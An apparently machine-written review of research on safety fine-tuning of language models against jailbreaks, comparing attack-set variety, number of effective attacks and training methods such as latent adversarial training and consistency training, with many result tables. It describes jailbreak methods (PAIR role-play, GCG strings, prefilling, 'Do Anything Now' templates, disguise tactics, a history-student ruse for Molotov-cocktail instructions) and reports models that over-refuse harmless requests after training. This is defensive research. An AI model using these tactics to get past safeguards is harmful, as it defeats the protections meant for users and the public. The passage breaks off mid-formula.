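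The other four attackers don't allow a fair comparison of the tuned copies. PPO + Novelty and REINFORCE score zero against every copy. After correcting the transposed figures, no copy allows more than about five of the 1,024 imitation attacks. The GFlowNet + MLE results do differ between copies, but one copy has an advantage because it was trained on prompts from that attacker. The same copy also has an advantage in the plain GFlowNet column, so only the in-context column is close to neutral.

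Lee and colleagues describe the imitation and in-context prompts as diverse but ineffective, and fine-tuning on them achieved almost nothing. Variety is therefore not enough if the prompts don't work. The GFlowNet + MLE set has at least three times as many effective attacks as any of the weak sets, which could explain its success without any appeal to variety.

The REINFORCE result is the obvious objection to this view. The REINFORCE set has the most attacks in the table, but they are near-copies, and training on them protected Gemma no better than training on the weak sets did.

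The strength view can accommodate this if it counts only different effective attacks, so that a thousand copies of one prompt count as one. This gives variety some role, but perhaps a small one, because avoiding duplicates is a much weaker requirement than covering many topics and styles of attack. A developer could avoid duplicates by using a thousand different questions about burglary.

The toy calculation from the coverage argument shows how the two requirements can combine. With the same eight regions and the same constant of 50, and with ineffective prompts contributing nothing:

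- 872 effective attacks spread evenly (109 per region) leave 11% of attacks working.
- 118 spread evenly (about 15 per region) leave 74%.
- 1,008 in a single region leave 87.5%.

The real experiment has roughly this pattern, with one good result and two poor ones. The constants are invented, but the calculation shows why the number of attacks could still matter despite REINFORCE's failure, and why variety could still matter despite the failure of the weak sets.

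Yun and colleagues' experiment is more useful here because it includes four strong attack sets. Applying their attackers' success rates to 1,024 prompts gives these approximate counts, averaged over the four target models:

| Attack set | Effective attacks | Mean defence rate after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| In-context | 20 | 52.3% |
| Imitation | 20 | 55.8% |
| PPO + Novelty | 835 | 82.9% |
| Active Attacks | 910 | 99.7% |
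| REINFORCE | 945 | 81.5% |
| GFlowNet | 990 | 91.0% |

The untuned models had a mean defence rate of 39.6%. The two weak sets raised it by 13 to 16 points, and the four strong sets raised it by 42 to 60. Even the repetitive REINFORCE set did far better than the weak ones, which is the best evidence in these experiments that strength matters in its own right. But among the four strong sets, the number of effective attacks doesn't predict the defence rate. Active Attacks had about 80 fewer effective attacks than the GFlowNet, yet its defence rate was almost nine points higher.

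### Do unique attacks predict protection?

Counting unique attacks should settle the matter, because the count excludes both failed attacks and near-copies. Kwon and colleagues report the numbers needed to test this. In the table below, the successful prompts come from a single run of 1,024, and the other figures are averages over three runs.

| Copy tuned on | Unique attacks | Successful prompts | Stable-GFlowNet attacks still working | In-context attacks still working |
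|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable-GFlowNet | 134 | 976 | 0.75% | 0.10% |
| GFlowNet | 18 | 962 | 22.53% | 0.52% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 75 | 79 | 56.25% | 0.72% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 33 | 38 | 83.24% | 0.94% |

The number of unique attacks is a poor predictor of how the copies rank. The copies rank in the same order in the in-context and Stable-GFlowNet columns, and that order matches the number of successful prompts, not the number of unique attacks. The order for attacks from the plain GFlowNet also matches the number of successful prompts. This is only modest support for the strength view, because four sets would fall into a given order by chance one time in 24, and the order in the in-context column depends on differences of a few prompts.

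The result also depends on Rainbow Teaming's disputed success rate. If the 66% in the main results were correct, its set would have contained about 677 effective attacks and still given the worst protection, which would contradict the pattern. Another reason to trust the smaller figure is that Rainbow Teaming's number of unique attacks equals its number of successes on all four tuned copies. On one copy, for example, it has 18 unique attacks and a success rate of 1.76%, which is 18 of 1,024 prompts. If nearly every success on the untuned model is also distinct, the 33 unique attacks there imply a success rate of about 3%.

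Kwon and colleagues attribute Rainbow Teaming's poor results to the fixed grid of topics and styles that confines its attacks. The cause may instead be that it had only 38 working prompts. Duplication would have produced about 24 copies of each, but that evidently didn't make up for the shortage.

However, the GFlowNet's own prompts were nearly copies of one another. They used about 78 different words, compared with about 2,400 for Jailbreak-R1, and only 2% of their three-word sequences were distinct, compared with 98%. The 962 GFlowNet prompts probably don't contain twelve times as much information as Jailbreak-R1's 79, so the number of successful attacks probably doesn't explain the gains either.

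Similarity between the training and test attacks may explain more of the gains. The plain GFlowNet and Stable-GFlowNet both train the same attacker model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, while Jailbreak-R1 and Rainbow Teaming generate their prompts in quite different ways. The copy tuned on GFlowNet attacks was therefore trained on prompts much like the Stable-GFlowNet prompts used to test it.

The GFlowNet copy's lead shrinks when the attacks come from a different source, as it should if resemblance matters. Of the Stable-GFlowNet attacks that worked on the untuned model, the GFlowNet copy blocks about 76% and the Rainbow Teaming copy about 10%, a lead of 66 points. Of the Jailbreak-R1 attacks that worked, the two copies block about 60% and 35%, a lead of 25 points. (One of these figures may be wrong, because the number of unique attacks printed beside it repeats the neighbouring cell.) So resemblance could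 account for more than half of the lead, and the rest could come from the number of working prompts. Kwon and colleagues didn't try the cleaner test of rewriting Jailbreak-R1's scenarios as short requests and tuning another copy on them.

### Hundreds of thousands of examples

Comparisons between attackers at around a thousand prompts can't show how protection grows with the number of prompts. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), by researchers at the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI and two other universities, describes the largest early attempt to find out. The researchers started with people instead of an attacker model. Two public collections of chatbot conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, contain many attempts that users made on their own initiative to get around a model's refusals.

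The researchers took the conversations that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged and kept about 16,850 prompts that drew harmful answers from a lightly safety-trained model. They read about 200 of these and identified 35 tactics. GPT-4 then searched the rest for those tactics and new ones. It found 105,438 instances, which clustering reduced to 5,688 distinct tactics. These include putting a content warning before the harmful material and hiding the request in a joke.

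To turn the tactics into attacks, a language model takes a plain harmful request and rewrites it using between two and seven tactics chosen at random. Filters then remove rewrites that have drifted off topic or lost their harmful intent. The resulting dataset, WildJailbreak, has about 262,000 prompts with answers, of four types:

- 50,050 plain harmful requests, with refusals.
- 50,050 plain harmless requests that look like harmful ones, with helpful answers.
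- 82,728 disguised harmful requests, with refusals.
- 78,706 harmless requests in the same kinds of disguise, with helpful answers.

WildJailbreak is large and varied, but its filters don't check whether an attack works on a particular target model. The strength of its attacks therefore depends on the model that a developer wants to protect.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a base model without safety training, on 300,000 general examples plus 50,000 of each WildJailbreak type. In other runs, they left out some types. The table gives attack success rates for plain harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, for "Do Anything Now" prompts (human-written templates that tell the model to ignore its rules), and for held-out WildJailbreak attacks from the same generator. The last column gives the share of disguised harmless requests that the model refused.

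| WildJailbreak data used | HarmBench | Do Anything Now | WildJailbreak attacks | Harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 66.0% | 71.0% | 0.8% |
| All four types | 3.1% | 14.0% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Plain only | 1.9% | 43.7% | 57.5% | 1.2% |
| Disguised only | 20.8% | 16.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Harmful only | 5.7% | 36.7% | 0.2% | 54.4% |
| Disguised harmful only | 32.1% | 44.3% | 1.0% | 54.8% |

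These results count against the view that the number of attacks is enough. Training on plain examples, apparently about 100,000 of them, lowered the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks only from 71.0% to 57.5%. A similar number of disguised examples lowered it to 2.5%, but left the model more vulnerable to plain requests. At this scale, a shortage of examples can't explain the weaker result, so the kinds of attack in the set must matter.

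Adding the harmless examples to the disguised attacks also reduced the success rate of Do Anything Now prompts, from 44.3% to 16.0%. These examples contain no attacks, so counting only the attacks in a training set would miss their effect. They may help because a model that sees the same disguises around harmless requests can't treat the disguise as a sign of an attack and has to work out what the user wants. Without them, the model refused more than half of the disguised harmless requests.

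The researchers also varied the amount of WildJailbreak data mixed with 150,000 general examples. As few as 2,000 items made the model much safer, but they needed up to 60,000 to get above 95% on a combined score for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. They conclude that scale matters for robust safety. However, a larger random sample of WildJailbreak also contains more tactics and combinations of tactics, so variety increased along with the number of items.

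### Where the gains level off

The best case for number over variety comes from *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, by Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center. They gathered 2,949 dangerous requests from nine public datasets and put them into about twenty attack styles, such as asking in the past tense or hiding the request in LaTeX code. This gave them 61,830 prompts, including the undisguised originals. They trained each target model only on prompts it had answered unsafely, so every training example was an effective attack. Each model had between 2,153 and 6,410 such examples.

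The researchers used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which shows the model a safe answer and an unsafe answer to the same prompt and trains it to prefer the safe one. They then tested the trained models on topics and attack styles excluded from training. On two Llama 3.1 models and two Qwen 2.5 models, training on the full set lowered attack success rates by 10 to 30 percentage points. Most of the gain came from the first 2,000 examples, except on Qwen-2.5-7B, which improved roughly in proportion to the amount of data.

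Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues then varied the number of attack styles from 1 to 12 and the number of topics from 1 to 6. More variety reduced the attack success rate in some cases, but not significantly, and the amount of data had a stronger effect. They conclude that variety "helps with robustness but is not fundamental" and recommend training on at least thousands of examples.

This is evidence against the stronger claims for variety, but even the narrowest sets in the experiment were far from collapsed. A set with one attack style can still contain hundreds of different requests, from forging documents to harassing a neighbour, whereas REINFORCE's set contained practically one. The experiment suggests that a developer who already has many different requests gains little by adding styles, but a set of near-copies could still be almost useless.

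The test attacks are also less varied than "unseen attack styles" suggests. Seven of the nine test styles are variants of one method, FuzzLLM, so they dominate an average across styles. Another comes from ReNeLLM, which also supplied two of the training styles. Training on varied attacks might have helped more against a wider range of test attacks.

The number of examples a developer needs also depends on the model. Llama-3.1-8B became safer than Qwen-2.5-72B, a model nine times its size, after only 1,000 examples. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues couldn't find a reason for this in the two families' technical reports. Some of their models also began refusing many more harmless requests as the training sets grew.

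Other recent studies found that the gains level off even earlier. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) describes a dataset of 80,000 examples that teach a model to draft an answer and check it for safety before replying. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was already strongly robust after training on 500 of them, though with 15 passes through the data. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) studied models that send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks. Using a quarter to a half of the available attack samples usually protected these models about as well as using all of them, but results fluctuated more under stronger attacks such as Persuasion.

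*Reasoned Safety Alignment* also reports that a model trained on its full dataset resisted attacks better than one trained on 63,000 examples built only from WildJailbreak. The full set had 17,000 more examples and also drew on three other attack methods. If 500 examples already provide most of the protection, 17,000 more of the same kind would probably have added little, so the extra attack methods are the likelier cause.

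WildJailbreak's figure of 60,000 looks out of line with the rest, but the study started with a base model and removed refusals from the general training data. The other studies mostly improved models that had already learned to refuse many requests. WildJailbreak's target was also stricter, since the model had to answer harmless requests as well as refuse harmful ones.

If protection typically levels off somewhere between 500 and 2,000 effective examples, the number of attacks can explain why the weak sets in the cross-attack experiments failed. They had 20 to 270 effective attacks each, few enough that each additional one still helped. The number of attacks can't easily explain why Active Attacks beat the GFlowNet with 910 effective attacks against 990, or why Stable-GFlowNet beat it with 976 against 962, since differences that small should hardly matter at that size. The 500 to 2,000 range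 also comes from fairly varied collections. A set of near-identical attacks would presumably reach its limit much sooner and leave the model far less safe, as REINFORCE's 1,008 near-copies did with Gemma.

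## The view that the training method matters more than the attack set

The first two views disagree about what a good attack set contains, but both assume that safety comes from finding better attacks. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) reject this assumption in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*. They argue that nobody can search all the inputs that might draw out harmful behaviour, and that models trained on known attacks often fail against different ones. On this view, Active Attacks finds more attacks than REINFORCE does but still can't find them all, so developers should instead change how the model responds to anything that pushes it towards a harmful answer. Its safety would then depend less on which attacks they thought of.

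### Attacking the activations

A language model processes a prompt in a stack of layers. Each layer outputs lists of numbers, called activations, which the next layer takes as input. A disguised request can only work by changing these activations, so latent adversarial training (LAT) changes them directly instead of using disguised requests.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, apply the method to plain harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. Training alternates between two loops:

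1. The inner loop leaves the model alone and adjusts a small change to the activations until the harmful answer is as likely as possible. The change can't exceed a fixed size.
2. The outer loop keeps that change in place and adjusts the model until it refuses anyway.
3. The old change no longer works well, so the inner loop looks for a new one.

Let f be the layers before the change, g the layers after it, x_i a harmful request, y_i its refusal and δ_i the change. In the original form of LAT, the two loops solve

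$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

The loss L is high when the refusal is unlikely. The inner loop maximises it over changes no larger than ε, and the outer loop minimises it over the model's parameters θ. Sheshadri and colleagues call their version targeted because its inner loop makes a particular harmful answer more likely, whereas the original only makes the refusal less likely. They apply the changes to four layers at once and train on harmless conversations as well, so the model keeps its ordinary behaviour.

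Without the bound ε, the inner loop could overwrite the request completely, and the model would learn to refuse noise. Because the bound keeps the changes small, the method assumes that real attacks move the activations in ways that small, deliberately chosen changes can imitate.

The table gives attack success rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Both trained copies learned from plain requests only, so every row except the first tests a held-out attack family. In PAIR, an attacker model rewrites a request over several rounds, usually as role-play. Prefilling starts the model's response with the first words of a compliant answer. AutoPrompt and GCG optimise strings of tokens. Many-shot prompts contain many examples of an assistant complying.

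| Attack | No further training | Refusal training | Refusal training with LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

Refusal training on undisguised requests already blocks most of the optimised strings, which counts against the view that a model must see an attack style to resist it. But it fails on PAIR, where LAT makes the clearest difference. The LAT copy still answered 99.8% of harmless requests, lost about two and a half points on a general knowledge test, and took nine times as much computation to train as the refusal copy. The LAT copy's training also included adversarial training on its input embeddings, so the last column doesn't isolate the effect of changing deeper layers.

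On Llama 2, Sheshadri and colleagues compared LAT with R2D2, which searches for GCG strings during training and teaches the model to refuse them. LAT did at least as well on all but one measure, with over 700 times fewer passes through the model, because searching over continuous numbers takes much less computation than searching over words.

Sheshadri and colleagues found their Llama 3 LAT models relatively difficult to fool with handwritten prompts, but some still worked. In one, the user posed as a history student and asked about the history of Molotov cocktails, then how to make one. The team had clustered the training requests by meaning and kept one from each cluster, so both trained copies were trained on varied topics.

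### Many changes at once

In *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that LAT also lacks variety. Its inner loop finds one change at a time, usually aimed at a fixed harmful answer, so it mostly trains the model against direct compliance. Real attacks also produce harmful role-play, code and answers in other languages.

Their October 2026 method searches for 64 changes together and gives them no target answer. It adds each one to the activations at layer 10, then measures the average shift this causes at layer 20 across eight harmful requests. These 64 shifts form the columns of a matrix C, and the inner loop maximises its nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values:

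$$\max_{v_1,\dots,v_{64}} \|C\|_*, \qquad \|v_k\|=1$$

If all 64 shifts have length 1, the nuclear norm is 8 when they point the same way and 64 when they are all at right angles to each other. The inner loop can therefore increase the norm both by making the shifts larger and by making them more varied in direction. The outer loop trains the model to refuse harmful requests under these changes, while keeping its answers to harmless requests close to the original model's.

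Chen and colleagues trained models on 1,000 plain harmful requests and tested them against seven attack methods, including GCG, translation into other languages and CodeChameleon, which hides a request in encrypted code. They report StrongREJECT scores, which measure how convincing and specific a harmful answer is, with zero for a refusal, so a score of 4 does not mean that 4% of attacks succeeded. The table shows each model's average score across the seven attacks and the share of harmless but alarming-looking OR-Bench requests it refused.

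| Training | Qwen2.5-7B score | Refused | Llama-3-8B score | Refused | Mistral-7B score | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.4 | 5.6% | 15.7 | 10.0% | 50.8 | 1.2% |
| Targeted LAT | 10.2 | 21.5% | 6.6 | 38.4% | 12.7 | 4.7% |
| ReFAT | 8.9 | 16.7% | 7.2 | 29.9% | 12.1 | 3.6% |
| Deep-Refusal | 9.0 | 18.1% | 6.7 | 32.3% | 11.9 | 3.9% |
| DAT | 8.7 | 15.4% | 6.3 | 27.4% | 10.9 | 3.3% |
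| Target-free LAT | 4.1 | 12.5% | 4.2 | 19.5% | 5.3 | 4.2% |

ReFAT removes the single activation direction that refusals mostly depend on, and Deep-Refusal does the same at random layers and positions. DAT generates varied prompts but still targets a fixed harmful answer.

Target-free LAT has the lowest average on all three models. On Llama, however, nearly three quarters of its lead over DAT comes from CodeChameleon. The results on that attack are also the strongest evidence against the idea behind LAT. Targeted LAT lowered the attack's score by only about three points on each model, so training against small changes to the activations clearly doesn't protect a model from every attack. Target-free LAT cut the score to between 6 and 9, perhaps because some of the 64 changes made the model answer in code during training. Target-free LAT's refusal figures are less impressive than its ranking,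 since it roughly doubled refusals of harmless requests on Qwen and Llama and more than tripled them on Mistral. Its training data also included 1,000 other prompts from OR-Bench.

### Answering a disguised request like a plain one

Many models refuse a harmful request when somebody asks plainly. Consistency training uses the model's own answer to the plain request to train the model to answer a disguised version the same way. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) tests two forms of this. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) trains the model to write the same words. Activation consistency training (ACT) trains it to have similar activations over the text that the two prompts share at the end.

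For jailbreaks, BCT is close to plain refusal tuning. Lee and colleagues also had the target model write its own refusals, though they told it to refuse. BCT's main practical advantage is that developers don't have to rewrite old refusals when their policy changes.

Irpan and colleagues disguised HarmBench requests in several ways, such as role-play, added prefixes and suffixes, and burying the request in a long list of harmless ones. They kept pairs where the model refused the plain version and answered the disguised one, which left 830 to 1,330 examples. The first two columns of this table for Gemini 2.5 Flash give attack success rates on two test sets, and the last two give the share of harmless requests the model answered.

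| Training | ClearHarm | WildguardTest | XSTest answered | WildJailbreak answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Refusals from an older model | 11.2% | 13.9% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
| DPO | 3.5% | 8.1% | 83.7% | 63.8% |
| ACT | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| BCT | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |

The method clearly matters here, because training on the same kind of attack data left the ClearHarm attack success rate at 2.9% with BCT and 52.2% with ACT. But ACT, which works on the activations, gave the weakest protection, and the three methods that train on written answers ended up much closer together. One of those three was ordinary fine-tuning on an older model's refusals, which did better than BCT on the small Gemma 3 4B, with a ClearHarm success rate of 3.9% against 33.7%.

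These models were also trained on several kinds of disguise. The tests mix those disguises with new ones, and results aren't reported separately for each, so the tests can't show whether consistency training helps more against an unfamiliar attack family than refusal tuning does.

### A hundred requests in one style

*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, May 2026) used a much narrower attack set for training, with 100 HarmBench requests and one PAIR-style jailbreak for each. Han and colleagues suspected that BCT makes models memorise a fixed set of refusals, so their method trains the model on responses it generates during training.

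The model first answers the disguised request x̃. A frozen copy of the original model then reads the same answer as if it were a reply to the plain request x, and training lowers the difference between their log-probabilities for each token y_t:

$$\delta_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t},\tilde{x}) - \log \pi_0(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)$$

If the model opens with "Sure" with probability 0.6, and the frozen copy gives that word a probability of 0.001 after the plain request, the log probabilities differ by 6.4 and training strongly discourages the word. If both would open with an apology, training has little to correct.

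Han and colleagues tested the models with PAIR-style jailbreaks on 100 other requests. They then trained an adaptive attacker against each finished model and gave it eight sessions of five attempts for each of 83 requests. The table gives attack success rates.

| Target model | Test | No further training | BCT | On-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Fixed attacks | 31.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | Adaptive attacker | 95% | 16.9% | 0.0% |
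| Qwen3-8B | Fixed attacks | 37.8% | 4.1% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Adaptive attacker | 100% | 12.0% | 1.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Fixed attacks | 36.2% | 0.0% | 1.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Adaptive attacker | 94% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

If these results hold up, a hundred jailbreaks in one style can protect a model against new requests and a fresh search. That is far fewer than the 500 to 2,000 examples at which protection levelled off in the studies of attack numbers. The comparison with BCT is less reliable because the paper's figures for BCT against the adaptive attacker disagree. The abstract gives an average defence rate of 87%, the main text gives an average attack success rate of 5%, and the detailed results above average 9.6%.

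The two methods also had different amounts of training, which might explain some of on-policy training's lead. On Qwen3-4B, BCT made five passes over one fixed refusal per prompt, or about 500 examples. On-policy training sampled eight answers per prompt on each of 18 passes, or about 14,400 in all.

BCT's perfect score on gpt-oss-20b is also unimpressive because the model's accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 90.6% to 6.8%, and a model that can barely answer anything won't give useful instructions for a crime. Han and colleagues attribute the drop to over-refusal. The on-policy copy kept 88.4%, but on Qwen3-8B the same method lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 59.2%, which is more than minimal degradation.

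This study tested jailbreaks only from the attack family used in training. The fixed attacks were all PAIR-style role-play and scenarios, with no ciphers or optimised strings, and the adaptive attacker also started from PAIR examples. The attack set was narrow in style but covered a hundred different requests, unlike REINFORCE's near-copies. The results show that a good training method can make a model much more robust with a small attack set, at least against attacks in the style it was trained on.

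### Variety inside the method

Supporters of varied attack sets have a good reply to all this, and Chen and colleagues supply much of the evidence for it. They measure the variety of the harmful answers that their changes produce, using semantic entropy. A program groups answers with similar meanings, and if a share p_m falls in group m, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_m p_m \log p_m$$

Entropy is zero when every answer belongs to one group and rises as the answers spread out. Over nine updates of the inner loop, the average entropy among harmful answers rose from 0.07 to 0.70. With natural logarithms, two equally common kinds of answer would give about 0.70, which is modest for 64 changes.

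There is again a trade-off between variety and strength in the same record. The random changes at the start pointed in the most varied directions, but only 17% of the resulting answers were harmful. By the end, the directions were somewhat less varied and 67% of the answers were harmful. Variety alone was of little use, as it was for the weak attackers in Lee and colleagues' experiment.

Chen and colleagues also ran an ablation on Qwen2.5-7B, keeping the training data and other settings the same. Plain refusal tuning gave the least protection, targeted LAT did better, and training with 512 changes did best. Training with only the 64 most dissimilar changes worked as well as using all 512. They conclude that coverage, not the number of changes, makes the model robust.

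The ablation doesn't quite show that, because no copy of the model trained on 64 similar changes. In a separate test, most of the gain from adding changes had arrived by 64, so 64 randomly chosen changes might have worked just as well. Targeted LAT also accounts for roughly 76% to 84% of the drop in average attack scores between the untrained models and target-free LAT. Some of that must come from practising refusals, but it leaves only about 16% to 24% of the drop for the extra variety to explain.

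Even if the reply is right, it changes what developers need to collect. Both LAT teams started from plain requests and used the inner loop to create the variety, rather than having an attacker model write thousands of prompts.

None of these experiments compares a better method on a narrow attack set with plain refusal tuning on a varied one. The closest is Chen and colleagues' ablation, which gives both methods the same 1,000 requests. It supports the claim that the method matters, but showing that it matters more than the attack set requires varying both. A developer could tune four copies of a target model, one for each combination of method (refusal tuning or LAT) and attack set (REINFORCE's near-copies or the Active Attacks set), then test them all on an unrelated attack family. If the method matters more, LAT on the near-copies should beat refusal tuning on the varied set.

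## What variety adds when the number of examples is equal

Most of the cross-attack grids used 1,024 prompts per attacker, and Yun and colleagues also gave every reinforcement learning method the same number of queries to the judge. The attack sets can still be unequal under either rule, because one attacker can produce 20 effective attacks and another 990 with the same budget. To measure what variety adds, researchers have to hold constant everything else that a better attacker improves.

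### What has to stay the same

At least five things could pass for an effect of variety:

- The number of effective attacks, since the target learns little from prompts it already refuses.
- The strength of each attack, meaning how often it works when somebody repeats it.
- The number of training steps, because a target that trains for longer changes more.
- The safe answers, which can teach a firm refusal or a vague one.
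- The attacker model, because its habits of length and phrasing may happen to resemble the test attacks.

Attack strength needs its own control because a prompt that works once in 64 tries and one that works 60 times both count as effective. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) measured how much strength matters in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*. They took 5,000 disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak, drew 64 answers to each from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and had three judges vote on every answer. The model gave harmful answers sometimes but not always on 2,388 of the prompts. They then tuned one copy of the model on the hardest half of these prompts and another on a random half. Each prompt had the same safe answer in both sets, and both copies also trained on the same harmless requests.

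New WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 5.1% of the time against the copy tuned on the hardest half and 7.9% of the time against the copy tuned on the random half. On the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the rates were 3.4% and 6.8%. So models tuned on two attack sets of the same size, from the same source and with the same kind of safe answers, can differ by a factor of two in how many attacks succeed against them. An experiment on variety that doesn't match the strength of the attacks could produce a gap like this by accident.

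The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the copy tuned on the hardest half also saw its prompts in order of difficulty. Its 8B version refused 49% of disguised harmless requests, against 30% for the random half, so part of its advantage may come from refusing more requests of any kind. When Gupta and colleagues left out the harmless requests, the gap shrank to a point or less, because both copies already blocked nearly everything and the test was too easy to show much difference between the attack sets.

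The safe answers may matter even more. In *TRIDENT*, Wu, Mao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 3,000 harmful requests from each of several datasets. HH-RLHF and SAFE-RLHF already included answers, and GPT-4o-mini wrote them for the four datasets that had none. The table compares two measures of variety with the average attack success rate on five public benchmarks. An attack counts as successful only if GPT-4o-mini gives the answer the highest of five harm scores. WildBreak is Wu and colleagues' name for prompts from the WildTeaming project.

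| Training set | Safe answers | Share of distinct words | Evenness of topics (entropy) | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 32.8% |
| WildBreak | GPT-4o-mini | 0.56 | 5.49 | 8.8% |
| AART | GPT-4o-mini | 0.27 | 5.19 | 10.2% |
| ATTAQ | GPT-4o-mini | 0.39 | 5.08 | 11.8% |
| WildChat | GPT-4o-mini | 0.53 | 5.56 | 15.6% |
| SAFE-RLHF | Its own | 0.45 | 5.25 | 14.8% |
| HH-RLHF | Its own | 0.53 | 5.51 | 27.8% |

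HH-RLHF is one of the more varied sets by both measures, but it gave the worst protection by a wide margin, probably because of the answers it contains. On HarmBench, the copy tuned on HH-RLHF gave answers without refusal phrases 46% of the time, slightly more often than the untuned model, so it can't have learned much about refusing. Variety also doesn't predict the ranking of the four sets that share an answer writer. WildChat covers topics most evenly but protects least, while AART has the least varied wording and protects second best.

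Very uniform answers could cause a different problem. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) argues that more diverse data "may have limited impact" because safe completions are so redundant, and that the training objective should allow for this. If that's right, an experiment could vary its prompts a great deal and find no benefit because every prompt is paired with the same apology. A fair test would use the same answer writer throughout and check that the varied prompts don't also get more varied answers.

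### Wording, topics and tactics

Wu and colleagues also ran three experiments on their own data, changing one kind of variety at a time. They built the dataset by having an uncensored model play characters, such as a cybercriminal or a cunning politician, and write requests these characters might make across 14 categories of harm. A filter removed requests that overlapped too much with earlier ones.

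To test variety in wording, they made two less varied sets. For one, a model rewrote the requests in simpler vocabulary but kept the harmful intent. The other contained the requests that most resembled each other. They cut these two sets and the original to 3,000 examples each. Averaged over the six benchmarks that don't use their own data, the attack success rate was 26.2% without fine-tuning, 19.0% after tuning on the simplified requests, 18.5% after tuning on the similar ones, and 12.3% after tuning on the original set.

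The simplified set is the better comparison, because picking similar requests probably narrows the topics as well as the wording. A gain of nearly seven points from wording alone is larger than one might expect. But simplified requests may also work less often as attacks, so attack strength could explain part of the gain.

In the test of topic variety, one copy of the model was trained on only the first two of the 14 harm categories, and another on all 14. Both became safer overall. The narrow copy did somewhat better than the broad one on its own two categories and worse on the other 12, which is close to what the coverage argument predicts for a fixed number of examples. The narrow copy still improved on those 12, so some protection carried over. The test requests came from the same generator as the training requests, so the result is only weak evidence about attacks written in other ways.

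The largest differences came from varying the attack tactics. Wu and colleagues compared three disguised versions of the same sample of their requests. For the first, they put the requests in the past tense. For the second, they used ReNeLLM, which combines paraphrase, misspelling and changes of structure. For the third, they used a mixture of six methods, including ciphers, translation into less common languages and persona modulation (writing the request in a character's voice). The table shows attack success rates on four of their seven benchmarks.

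| Copy tuned on | Past-tense requests | Persona modulation | Do Anything Now | JailbreakV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41% | 44% | 49% | 45% |
| Past tense | 12% | 49% | 30% | 28% |
| ReNeLLM | 20% | 36% | 26% | 24% |
| Six methods | 3% | 9% | 20% | 19% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that varied tactics are crucial for a robust defence, but the first column fits that conclusion poorly. The copy tuned on six methods blocked past-tense requests better than the copy tuned only on past-tense requests, even though only a fraction of the six-method copy's examples can have been in the past tense. Broader coverage should help with unfamiliar tactics, but it shouldn't work better against a tactic than training on that tactic alone.

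The strength of the attacks explains this better than their variety. When Wu and colleagues built the mixed set, they replaced a plain request with a disguised one only if the disguised one got past Llama-3.1-8B, the model they later fine-tuned. They describe no such filter for the past-tense and ReNeLLM sets. On the older Llama-3.0-8B, the mixed set succeeded 81% of the time, past-tense requests 42% and ReNeLLM requests 34%. The mixed set therefore had about twice as many effective attacks for the same number of examples. A filter that keeps successful disguises would raise the success rate whether or not the tactics varied, although Wu and colleagues take the 81% as a sign that combining tactics makes attacks more effective.

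The persona column also overstates the mixed set's advantage, because persona modulation was one of the set's six methods. On Do Anything Now and JailbreakV, which are closer to held-out attacks, the mixed copy leads the ReNeLLM copy by only five or six points. Little of that gap is left for variety to explain once the difference in strength is also taken into account.

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues didn't have this problem, since all their training prompts were effective attacks and the safe answers for every set came from the same two models, Mistral 7B and Phi 3 Small. They found no significant benefit from extra attack styles, so the advantage of mixed tactics seems to mostly disappear once every attack in the set works. This is only a good guess, because the two teams also used different starting models, training methods and tests.

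### Varying the harmful answers

Safety fine-tuning can also use examples of what the model should not write. In *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026) kept the harmful requests the same and varied the harmful answers. They collected up to 64 answers per request from the target model, selected the harmful ones, and used reinforcement learning to train the model to avoid them and prefer its own refusals.

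They compared three ways of generating the 64 answers:

- Plain sampling draws each answer independently, so most of them repeat the model's usual refusal.
- Diverse beam search writes the answers side by side and penalises them for choosing the same tokens.
- Their own method, Progressive Diverse Population Sampling (PDPS), starts 1,024 answers and stops each after 64 tokens. It keeps 256, extends them by another 64 tokens, keeps 64 of those and finishes them.

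At each cut, PDPS looks for the set A of n partial answers that maximises

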